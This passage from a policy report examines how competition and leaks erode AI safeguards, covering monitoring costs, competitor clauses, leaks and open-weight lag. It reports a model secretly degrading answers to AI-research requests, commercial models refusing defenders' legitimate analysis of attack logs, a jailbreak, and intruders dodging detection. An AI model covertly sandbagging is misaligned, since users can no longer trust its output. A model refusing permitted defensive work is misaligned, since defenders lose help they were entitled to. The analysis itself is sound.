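Refusals can drive defenders to models that nobody else controls. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Models from commercial providers, which Hugging Face did not name, refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Hugging Face still recommended that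 providers keep their safeguards, and that defenders have a vetted model of their own ready for work that hosted models refuse. Other customers may instead move to the provider that refuses least.

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored, so monitoring models that cost $100 million to run would add about $20 million. The proportion varies a lot between tasks, and it isn't a share of the company's total computing. To limit the cost, OpenAI runs simple detectors on every token a model produces and sends only suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

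OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this monitoring, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). OpenAI therefore does not have to raise its prices above its rivals' to cover monitoring, but it also keeps whatever it saves by monitoring less. For example, it could send fewer cases to the expensive investigators without customers noticing. In September, however, it extended monitoring to all public use of Astra that involves tools.

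Developers also see plenty of evidence that their safeguards are too strict and little that they are too loose. A customer whose harmless request gets blocked may complain or cancel within hours, while an attacker who gets help stays quiet. This would tempt even a company without competitors to loosen its safeguards, and competitors make each complaint more likely to end in a lost customer.

### Restrictions that Anthropic changed

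Both companies said at launch that they planned to reduce unnecessary blocking. If they later do so, that alone doesn't show that a rival forced them to, and each change needs its own explanation.

Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed a hidden limit on using the model for advanced AI research, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When the system detected such a request, it weakened the model's answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that enforcing it this way "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Within hours of the release, critics, including safety experts who usually side with the company, called the limit "secret sabotage". By the next day, Goldman reported, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It warned that users might see more false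 alarms while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic kept the limit and gave up only the secrecy. The secrecy gave some protection, since users who don't know they have hit a limit have no reason to rephrase their request. Anthropic abandoned it because of complaints and presented no evidence that it was unnecessary, so strictly speaking this was a small case of safeguard erosion. The decision was probably still right, because the protection didn't justify the risk that honest researchers could base their work on answers Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

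It's unclear how much competition contributed. A rival could have won over critics like these, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to give in. But the restriction also made it harder for competitors to use Fable 5 to build their own models, so a company worried about its rivals would have had reason to keep it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried.

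Customer annoyance also had less influence than one might expect. The cybersecurity classifiers interrupted far more people than the hidden limit did, yet Anthropic tightened them that same month. The hidden limit affected few users, but they could say that Anthropic had deceived them.

Anthropic later refined Fable 5's biology safeguards as well. At launch, these covered most requests about biology and chemistry, so Anthropic could allow many more ordinary laboratory questions without helping anyone make a weapon. The change is recalibration if the new classifier stops as many dangerous requests as the old one in the same tests, including tests with jailbreaks. A drop in complaints would not show that it does.

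### The argument from marginal risk

Controls can also weaken because of the argument that, if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking it here protects nobody and only burdens honest users. By this reasoning, the marginal risk of a release is small when a close substitute is available.

Three things have to be true for the argument to work:

- The substitute is as good at the dangerous task. Similar average scores aren't enough, because a model may match another at finding flaws and still be much worse at combining them into an attack.
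- The people who would misuse the new model would otherwise use the substitute. A state's hackers will look for the best tool available, while a bored teenager may try only the chatbot already on their phone.
- The substitute is as easy to get and use. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the parameters of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised AI chips. Few people can do that at home.

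Anthropic relied on this kind of argument in June, after testing other models. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find. Because the task was identical and those models were already public, the finding supports the claim that this one jailbreak added little risk, but it doesn't justify removing the safeguards from everything else Fable 5 can do.

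A low price can also make a substitute easier to use. Commey cites estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute that running a long simulated attack at advertised prices costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures leave out hardware, skilled labour and access to a target. They are also weak evidence about the strongest models, which are the ones that developers restrict.

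A company that dismisses the harm of releasing a model because rivals will release anyway can't then count the full benefit of the release. If attackers lose nothing when the model stays restricted because they can use a rival's, defenders can use the rival's model too, and the release does them little good. The company can justify the release only if defenders have more trouble than attackers getting the rival's model, or if its own model is better for harmless work.

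The argument that rivals will release anyway is also weaker than the argument that they already have, because the prediction can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each loosen their safeguards because they expect the other to, both predictions come true and each developer can claim it made no difference. Yet neither would have loosened its safeguards if it had expected the other to keep theirs.

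### The moving baseline

The marginal risk of a release depends on the baseline it is measured against. If ten releases each add 10% to the risk that exists at the time, the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10), even though each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

Measuring risk from a fixed starting point, by contrast, limits the total increase. Suppose total risk may rise no more than 50% above its level in a chosen year, and each release raises it by 10% over the level before that release. Four releases would bring the increase to 46%, and a fifth would take it to 61%, so the fifth developer would have to wait or add stronger safeguards. This may seem unfair to the fifth developer, whose model is no worse than the first developer's.

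The objection is weaker when a release adds almost no risk. Ten releases that each add 0.1% raise the risk by only about 1%, and defenders fix flaws between releases, which can lower the baseline risk again. But nobody can measure the risk of a major cyberattack accurately enough to tell an increase of 0.1% from one of 10%. A developer that wants to release a model and makes the estimate itself is likely to underestimate the increase each time, and these errors accumulate.

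OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses both kinds of baseline. To decide which dangers to track, OpenAI asks whether someone could cause the same harm with older tools, such as those available in 2021. But when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and their safeguards. OpenAI can therefore rate a capability as dangerous indefinitely but require less protection for it as rivals release similar models.

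### Who withholding delays

Commey models who gains when a developer releases a dual-use AI system that others may soon match. The model includes three groups: skilled attackers such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is convenient, and the many defenders without privileged access. While a developer withholds its system, skilled attackers and defenders look for substitutes. They may build one, steal one, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release.

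In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate λ. The chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), and a release adds capability only in that case. In Commey's illustrative example, skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the situation after one year is as follows:

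| Group | Chance of already having a substitute | Share of the capability that a release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders without access | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |

Withholding therefore delays opportunists most, because they don't look for substitutes. It delays defenders more than skilled attackers, which is the best argument for release, but this last result can reverse with other numbers. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, a release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

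The claim that rivals will release anyway mostly concerns skilled attackers. The faster these attackers find substitutes, the better release compares with restriction in the model. But restriction remains better, however quickly they find substitutes, if opportunistic misuse is severe enough or the permanent loss of control over published parameters is harmful enough. Even when a hostile state already has an equivalent AI system and withholding takes nothing from it, withholding may be justified if the opportunists it stops would do more harm than the excluded defenders would prevent.

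The same reasoning applies to safeguards that experts can remove. In the example, default safeguards on an open-weight model don't hinder skilled attackers at all, but they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive use 13% less effective. A safeguard can therefore be worth keeping even if a determined expert can get around it.

Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, through the developer's own servers or an approval process;
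- early access for selected defenders, followed by publication of the parameters;
- immediate publication of the parameters with default safeguards;
- immediate publication with hardly any safeguards.

Early access for defenders does best in the main example, slightly ahead of publication with safeguards. It gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With the main example's figures, defenders given a one-year window manage this about 70% of the time. If defenders deploy more slowly and attackers find substitutes within three months on average, the chance falls to 11%.

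Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards ranks first in 43.6% of cases, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with hardly any safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions, so these percentages aren't probabilities. Controlled access's share falls to 7.7% with narrower ranges and rises to 32.3% with wider ones. Its share also depends heavily on the level of opportunistic misuse, increasing from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of that range to 38.2% in the highest.

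These results don't transfer directly to Fable 5 or Astra. Under three of the four policies, anyone can eventually download the model, and the fourth makes no distinction between a vetted programme and a public service on the developer's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore can't use the results to decide how much a public model should block. The results are more useful as a reason to ask any company that cites a rival's release exactly who already has the substitute.

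Commey also notes that a company's interests can diverge from society's towards either too much restriction or too little. A company may restrict too much because controlled access brings in subscriptions, data and dependent customers, while the harm falls on defenders who are denied access. Or it may release too much to weaken a competitor or establish a standard, while strangers suffer the misuse. The claim that a rival's release makes safeguards pointless is convenient only for a company that gains from releasing too much, so it deserves more scrutiny when such a company makes it.

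### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

An earlier case shows that a rival's release can affect some restrictions and not others. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. Among other restrictions, it rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces, to prevent deepfakes, and blocked attempts to depict public figures. By late August, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a comparable generator, and switch off its safety filter.

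In September, OpenAI began to let DALL-E 2 users upload and edit photographs of faces, and on 28 September it abolished the waiting list. It credited better filters and what it had learned from earlier users. The timing suggests that competition also played a part, since the people who gained access were those who might otherwise have used Stable Diffusion. But OpenAI had been admitting people in large groups since July and already had more than 1.5 million users. It would probably have opened DALL-E 2 to everyone eventually, and Stable Diffusion may have led it to do so sooner.

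This added very little risk from people with a suitable graphics card and some technical skill, because they could already use Stable Diffusion to make the same edits unmonitored. It added more from casual users, since someone who wanted to alter a photograph of a classmate would find a website with a simple editing tool considerably easier to use. OpenAI also kept its rules against sexual and violent images and its block on public figures, although Stable Diffusion's users could get around equivalent limits. If an uncontrolled substitute had been sufficient reason to drop safeguards, OpenAI would have had reason to drop those too.

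### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Some developers have written the argument from marginal risk into their own rules. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI considers what to do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It sets three conditions:

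- OpenAI must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment.
- Its own safeguards must stay "more protective" than the rival's, and it must provide evidence of this.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as introducing stronger requirements for safeguards. Journalists Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already done so. This exception does extend to critical risk, the most dangerous level, but OpenAI could use it only if it met the attached conditions.

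The conditions are stricter than a bare promise to match competitors, because a rumour or forecast about a rival isn't enough and OpenAI would tell the public about the change. But the test of overall risk still uses the moving baseline, since OpenAI would measure the increase after the rival's release had already raised the risk. OpenAI also makes that assessment itself.

The requirement that OpenAI stay "more protective" than the other developer is only as strict as the least careful company's safeguards. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and two rivals at 6 and 3, the requirement would let OpenAI drop to just above 3 once the lowest-rated rival released a sufficiently dangerous model. If that model were open-weight, the requirement would demand almost nothing, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards entirely, and nearly any control on a hosted model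 is stronger. Only the assessment of overall risk would then limit how far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group may consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose that this affected the result. The published case for releasing Astra is based on the model's own safeguards, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also discussed rivals' models internally.

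Even if OpenAI used the clause to lower its own standard, it would still have to meet a legal one. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations in California and Europe, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further measures bring the risk down. That rule has no exception for what competitors do, although the company may use "market analyses" and "insights from other deployed models" when it estimates the risk. The legal framework also covers smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far below what the Preparedness Framework calls severe harm.

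OpenAI may change or drop the competitor clause. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and did not mention the clause. The clause's wording will be one of the more important parts of the new text, because a stricter standard for Critical models would matter less if OpenAI could still lower it in response to a rival.

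Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and moved this reasoning from an exception into the basic structure. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That promise does not require it to delay if it considers itself second.

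Google DeepMind's approach is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some protections do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. This makes most sense for security against theft, because securing one model protects the public much less if a thief can steal an equivalent one from a careless competitor. But Google DeepMind did not specify what would have to happen before it relaxed a protection, or promise to keep stronger protections than the least careful company.

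None of the three companies appears to have publicly invoked its clause to weaken the safeguards on a particular model. Anthropic's February revision is still the clearest case of competition weakening a written safety commitment, because the company withdrew its promise to pause and gave its competitors' behaviour as a reason. This did not immediately lead to weaker blocking, since Fable 5 came out in June with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied to a model. But Anthropic now has fewer obligations to keep those safeguards if doing so becomes expensive.

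### The case for and against such clauses

The main defence of competitor clauses is that strict safeguards at one company may reduce its influence without protecting anyone. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 harmful requests. The careful one blocks 99% of them and the other blocks 90%, so 110 get through. If the careful developer's strictness drives a fifth of its users to the other company, including a fifth of the attackers, 128 get through. If it had instead relaxed its blocking to 98% and kept all its users, 120 would have got through.

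In this example, a slightly weaker safeguard at the careful company makes everyone safer, but only if attackers move together with ordinary customers. If attackers already use whichever model blocks least, they are all at the other company, and 200 requests get through whether or not the careful company relaxes its safeguards. The example also assumes that customers leave because of the safeguard the company would relax. A company that loses customers over price or quality gains nothing by weakening its classifiers.

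Influence is harder to measure. A leading company has more money for safety research and more say over industry standards, and governments are more likely to listen to it. If it loses its position by holding back alone, less careful companies may take its place. This could be true, but it's difficult to test, because a company can always say it is saving its influence for a more important occasion. The argument would be stronger if the company said in advance what it would use the influence for and when it would accept a commercial loss.

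A developer's promise to keep a safeguard only while its rivals do might also help to keep those rivals careful. If a developer knows that others will follow when it drops a safeguard, it can't expect a lasting advantage from doing so. But this requires developers to observe each other's safeguards, and most of these are invisible from outside. Retaliation also hurts the public more than it hurts the rival, because it leaves the public with two models with weakened safeguards instead of one.

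Critics can also argue that a clause allowing lower standards after a rival's release shows undecided companies that careful ones won't hold their position for long. In the assurance game described earlier, each developer waits only if it is confident enough that the other will. The clause may reduce that confidence even if nobody ever uses it.

OpenAI's duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is the most useful protection against abuse, because customers, governments and its own staff could then ask for the evidence. The duty now applies only when the company formally lowers the safeguards it requires. It would be more effective if OpenAI also had to disclose when a competitor's model influenced an ordinary judgement that safeguards were sufficient, because such a judgement is an easier way to reach the same result.

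## Leaks of restricted models

A developer can keep all its safeguards in place and still lose control of a restricted model if someone gains unauthorized access or passes on confidential material. People use "leak" for several different events, only some of which the developer can undo.

| What leaks | What outsiders gain | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Use of the model until the developer notices | Yes, by cutting off access, but outsiders keep whatever the model has already produced |
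| The model's weights, another word for its parameters | A permanent copy that the developer can't monitor or block | No |
| The model's existence, or the code around it | Knowledge of the developer's plans and methods | No, but it can change the code, and outsiders still don't have the model |
| Flaws that the model has found | A list of targets, usable without the model | Only by getting each flaw patched |

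A leaked list of flaws could do harm sooner than stolen weights, because attackers would not have to find the flaws themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. But secrecy also hinders defenders. Anthropic's nondisclosure terms stopped members from sharing some information about flaws with other trusted organisations. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, asked the company to drop those terms and later welcomed its response, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Wider sharing warns more defenders, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the information before a patch is ready.

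### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a handful of outsiders were using it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public on 21 April. The outsiders belonged to a private online forum that gathers information about unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. They reached the model through a vendor's computing environment.

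The group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they had used the model regularly but avoided offensive tasks, reportedly to escape detection. Bloomberg's source also claimed they could access other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity, but The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) points out that good intentions are not a reliable safeguard for a model that can write working exploits.

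Anthropic gave more detail in its August risk report. After an outside tip in April, it confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose staff rate and write training examples, had obtained access to models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data. This is probably the case Bloomberg reported, since the month, the kind of vendor and the two-week period all match.

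The same report disclosed a larger failure on the platforms that these vendors use. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, and staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

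Those 50,000 people had permission to use the models, so this was not a leak. But Anthropic had left the vetting to the vendors, and it acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one. It also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Exposed files, source code and LLaMA's weights

Outsiders had known about Mythos since late March, when Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 files publicly accessible. One was a draft blog post describing the model and its cybersecurity risks. Anthropic blamed human error in its content management system, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap*.

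Days later, the company published around 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that this code connects the model to other software and contains some of the instructions that govern its behaviour. Competitors could study it to improve their own tools, and attackers might learn something about getting around the safeguards. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut past the normal release checks. Anthropic denied that and called the leak a packaging mistake. The company had made a similar mistake with an early version in February 2025. None of these exposures included a model's weights.

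Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial work. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing copies, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta had checked applicants, but every approved researcher received a full copy, so Meta had no real control after approval. Glasswing's members instead send requests to a hosted model, so a dishonest member could misuse it but would not have a copy to post online.

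Someone could still steal the weights from the developer. Anthropic's protections include limits on how fast data can leave its network and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. They are meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, says they are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. It also expects theft to become more tempting as it closes easier routes to its models, such as accounts with little identity checking.

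### Other suspected leaks

In June, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited an unnamed source who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group it was, how it had gained access, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the export controls. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported instead that the group was suspected of using the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. That would be a failure of the safeguards on a public model rather than a leak from a restricted programme.

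David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, argued in April that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, China must have done so already. This was a guess, and the forum had an insider's help. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, records no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. That is some evidence against Lindner's suspicion, but Anthropic can only report what it detects, and in April it needed a tip to discover the forum's access.

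Officials also worried about an organisation to which Anthropic itself had given access. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations for government approval and then added 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026) reports that the administration considered export controls at that point but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access. South Korea's three main operators denied any involvement. The dispute was about whom to trust with Mythos, as nobody has shown that the company leaked or misused it.

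Much less has been reported about leaks from other developers. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* mentions a brief, accidental exposure of unreleased OpenAI models, with no theft of weights. No leak from OpenAI's Daybreak or Google's Fairwind programme appears to have become public. Their security may be better, but outsiders would not necessarily hear of a leak. Bloomberg had a source and a live demonstration for its Mythos story, and an intruder who wanted to keep using a model would not provide either.

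### The arithmetic of a widening circle

According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Lindner said the leak was bound to happen because every organisation that joins makes a leak more likely. Lindner also estimated that thousands of people at the member companies probably had access.

If each member organisation has an independent 0.5% chance of a leak each year, as assumed earlier, the yearly chance of at least one leak among n organisations is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This is 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200. The expected number of leaks rises from 0.25 to 1 a year.

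These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the 0.5%. A true chance of 0.1% would give results of 5% and 18%, and a true chance of 2% would give 64% and 98%.

The risks are not independent either. Suppose 200 organisations rely on 20 contractors, ten organisations to each, and leaks happen only through a contractor. If each contractor has a 0.5% chance of a leak, every organisation still faces a 0.5% risk. The chance of at least one leak is 10%, down from 63% if the organisations' risks were independent, but a single failure exposes ten organisations at once. Dependence can also raise the risk, since what intruders learn from one company may help them breach the next. SiliconANGLE reported that the group that gained access to Mythos Preview had used details from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

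It may also be better to estimate the risk of a leak by counting people rather than organisations. If 5,000 people at 50 organisations each have a 0.01% chance of causing a leak, the total risk is 39%. It rises to 63% if the same organisations give access to twice as many staff. The count has to include everyone who can reach the model, including the developer's own suppliers. The April intruders came in through a vendor that evaluated models, so even a much smaller Glasswing might not have kept them out.

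### What rivalry contributes

Criminals would break into AI systems even if there were only one developer. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over poorly protected models, then used them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The attackers wanted computing power that someone else was paying for. A company without competitors could also misconfigure a database or publish the wrong files.

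Rivalry could make leaks more likely if it leads a developer to rush its checks on new members, hire more contractors to improve its models faster, or admit more partners before a competitor signs them up. The Mythos Preview case offers little support for the first or third possibility, because the intruders got in on launch day, before Glasswing had grown and before any rival could have responded to it.

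The case for blaming competitive pressure is somewhat stronger for the use of contractors. Developers use large amounts of human feedback to improve their models, and a company under less pressure might have managed with fewer than 50,000 people or vetted them itself. But haste does not explain why the biological classifiers stayed off for eleven months, since that was ample time to check the setting.

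Anthropic's decision to admit the South Korean company is the most plausible example of a developer admitting partners too quickly. But Anthropic had a defensive reason to include telecommunications companies, because they run networks that millions of people depend on. To blame competition, we would need to know whether Anthropic shortened its checks on the 50 added organisations because a rival was courting them.

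Publicity may also have played a part. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had effectively challenged outsiders to get in. Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing", though he runs a competitor, OpenAI. Anthropic had to explain why it was withholding its best model, and any honest explanation would have attracted curious people. Competition gives a company a reason to make such an announcement more dramatic, but the forum was already looking for unreleased models.

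Competition should improve security in one respect. A rival with stolen weights could offer much the same product without paying to develop it, so a developer has a strong commercial incentive to prevent the theft. It loses much less when a few people use a hosted model without permission, since most of the potential harm falls on whoever they attack. The developer therefore has less commercial incentive to secure a vendor's access than to secure the weights.

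### Closing access in hours

A developer that hosts its model can end a leak within hours of discovering it, which Meta could not do in 2023. Anthropic ended one in 90 minutes in April. When the export controls arrived in June, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users within a day. This is a strong reason to restrict access rather than hand out weights, even to people the developer trusts.

The developer can cut off access only after it learns of the leak, which in April took about two weeks, and doing so does not delete exploits that an intruder has already saved. An intruder may not need that long to produce one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found complete, working exploits in the morning.

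Faster detection can make up for giving more organisations access. If 50 organisations each have a 0.5% yearly chance of a leak, and each leak takes 14 days to discover, the developer should expect 3.5 days of unauthorised access a year. With 200 organisations, the figure rises to 14 days, but it falls to 2 if the developer discovers each leak in two days. Detecting leaks that quickly would improve security more than limiting the programme to 50 members, unless the intruder gets everything they want on the first day.

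## How long restricted access protects defenders

Even if a restricted model never leaks, the restriction stops protecting anyone once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The useful head start is the time until then, minus the time defenders need to find flaws, fix them and deploy the fixes.

Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers get an equally capable one. If defenders take one month to find the flaws and four to fix them and deploy the patches, they finish with a month to spare. With only a four-month lead, they would finish a month late, and attackers could look for the same flaws while some were still unpatched.

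Owners close their flaws at different times, though. Suppose the four months in this example is an average, and an owner is equally likely to close an open flaw in any month. Owners then close 71% of the flaws in time with a six-month lead (1 − e^(−5/4)) and 53% with a four-month lead (1 − e^(−3/4)). The shorter lead is still worth having. But an attacker may need only one open flaw, and even the longer lead leaves more than a quarter of them open.

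### How quickly rivals catch up

Defenders' lead ends at different times for different attackers. A rival developer's hosted model helps attackers only if they get past its safeguards, while an open-weight model helps anyone who can run it. The research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* (2025) that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' general abilities within a year. An attacker with only a home computer may therefore wait months longer than a gang that rents servers.

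In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI was close behind from the start. In February, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it then found that both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. The two models may not have been equal, since Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a multi-step attack.

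Open-weight models were further behind. In July, AISI measured the lag by finding older closed models with similar results. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does. On the ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

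By October the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was 6-7 months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December. Part of the difference may be deliberate. Moonshot says it reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but another developer could decide not to.

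The newest test relevant to Anthropic's forecast is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Kimi's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5 and about seven months after the first Glasswing members got Mythos Preview. Neither model completed the hardest range. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

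One part of the forecast, a comparable model without effective safeguards, came true slightly early. It's too soon to say whether "many" companies will have one by June 2027. The ranges test how well models break into networks, while Glasswing's members mostly look for unknown flaws in code. Kimi may still be well behind Mythos at finding such flaws, especially if Moonshot's reduction worked, so defenders may still have a lead there.

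The gap in skill can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model six months behind manages tasks about 41% as long as the leader's. With AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months, it would manage 59%. Defenders who always have the newest model therefore keep an advantage even after attackers match an older model. But each new model also finds flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have more to repair each time their lead is renewed.

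### Distillation

A rival can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The rival sends the better model many tasks, keeps the answers that work and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can take much less computing power than trial and error, because a weak model might need thousands of attempts to reach a solution that the stronger one has already written. In April 2026, Epoch AI discussed distillation, along with talent, as a way for Chinese and open-model companies to compete with the leaders.

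Restricted access makes distillation harder, because outsiders can't collect the model's answers in bulk. But a developer may sell a public version of the same model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, whose classifiers allow ordinary programming requests. Since Mythos Preview got its security skills from general improvements in coding and reasoning, a rival that distils only the programming answers may pick up some of the security skills too. It's unclear how many months this saves the rival. The measured lags already reflect any distillation so far, so they shouldn't be shortened again to account for it.

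### Flaws found and flaws fixed

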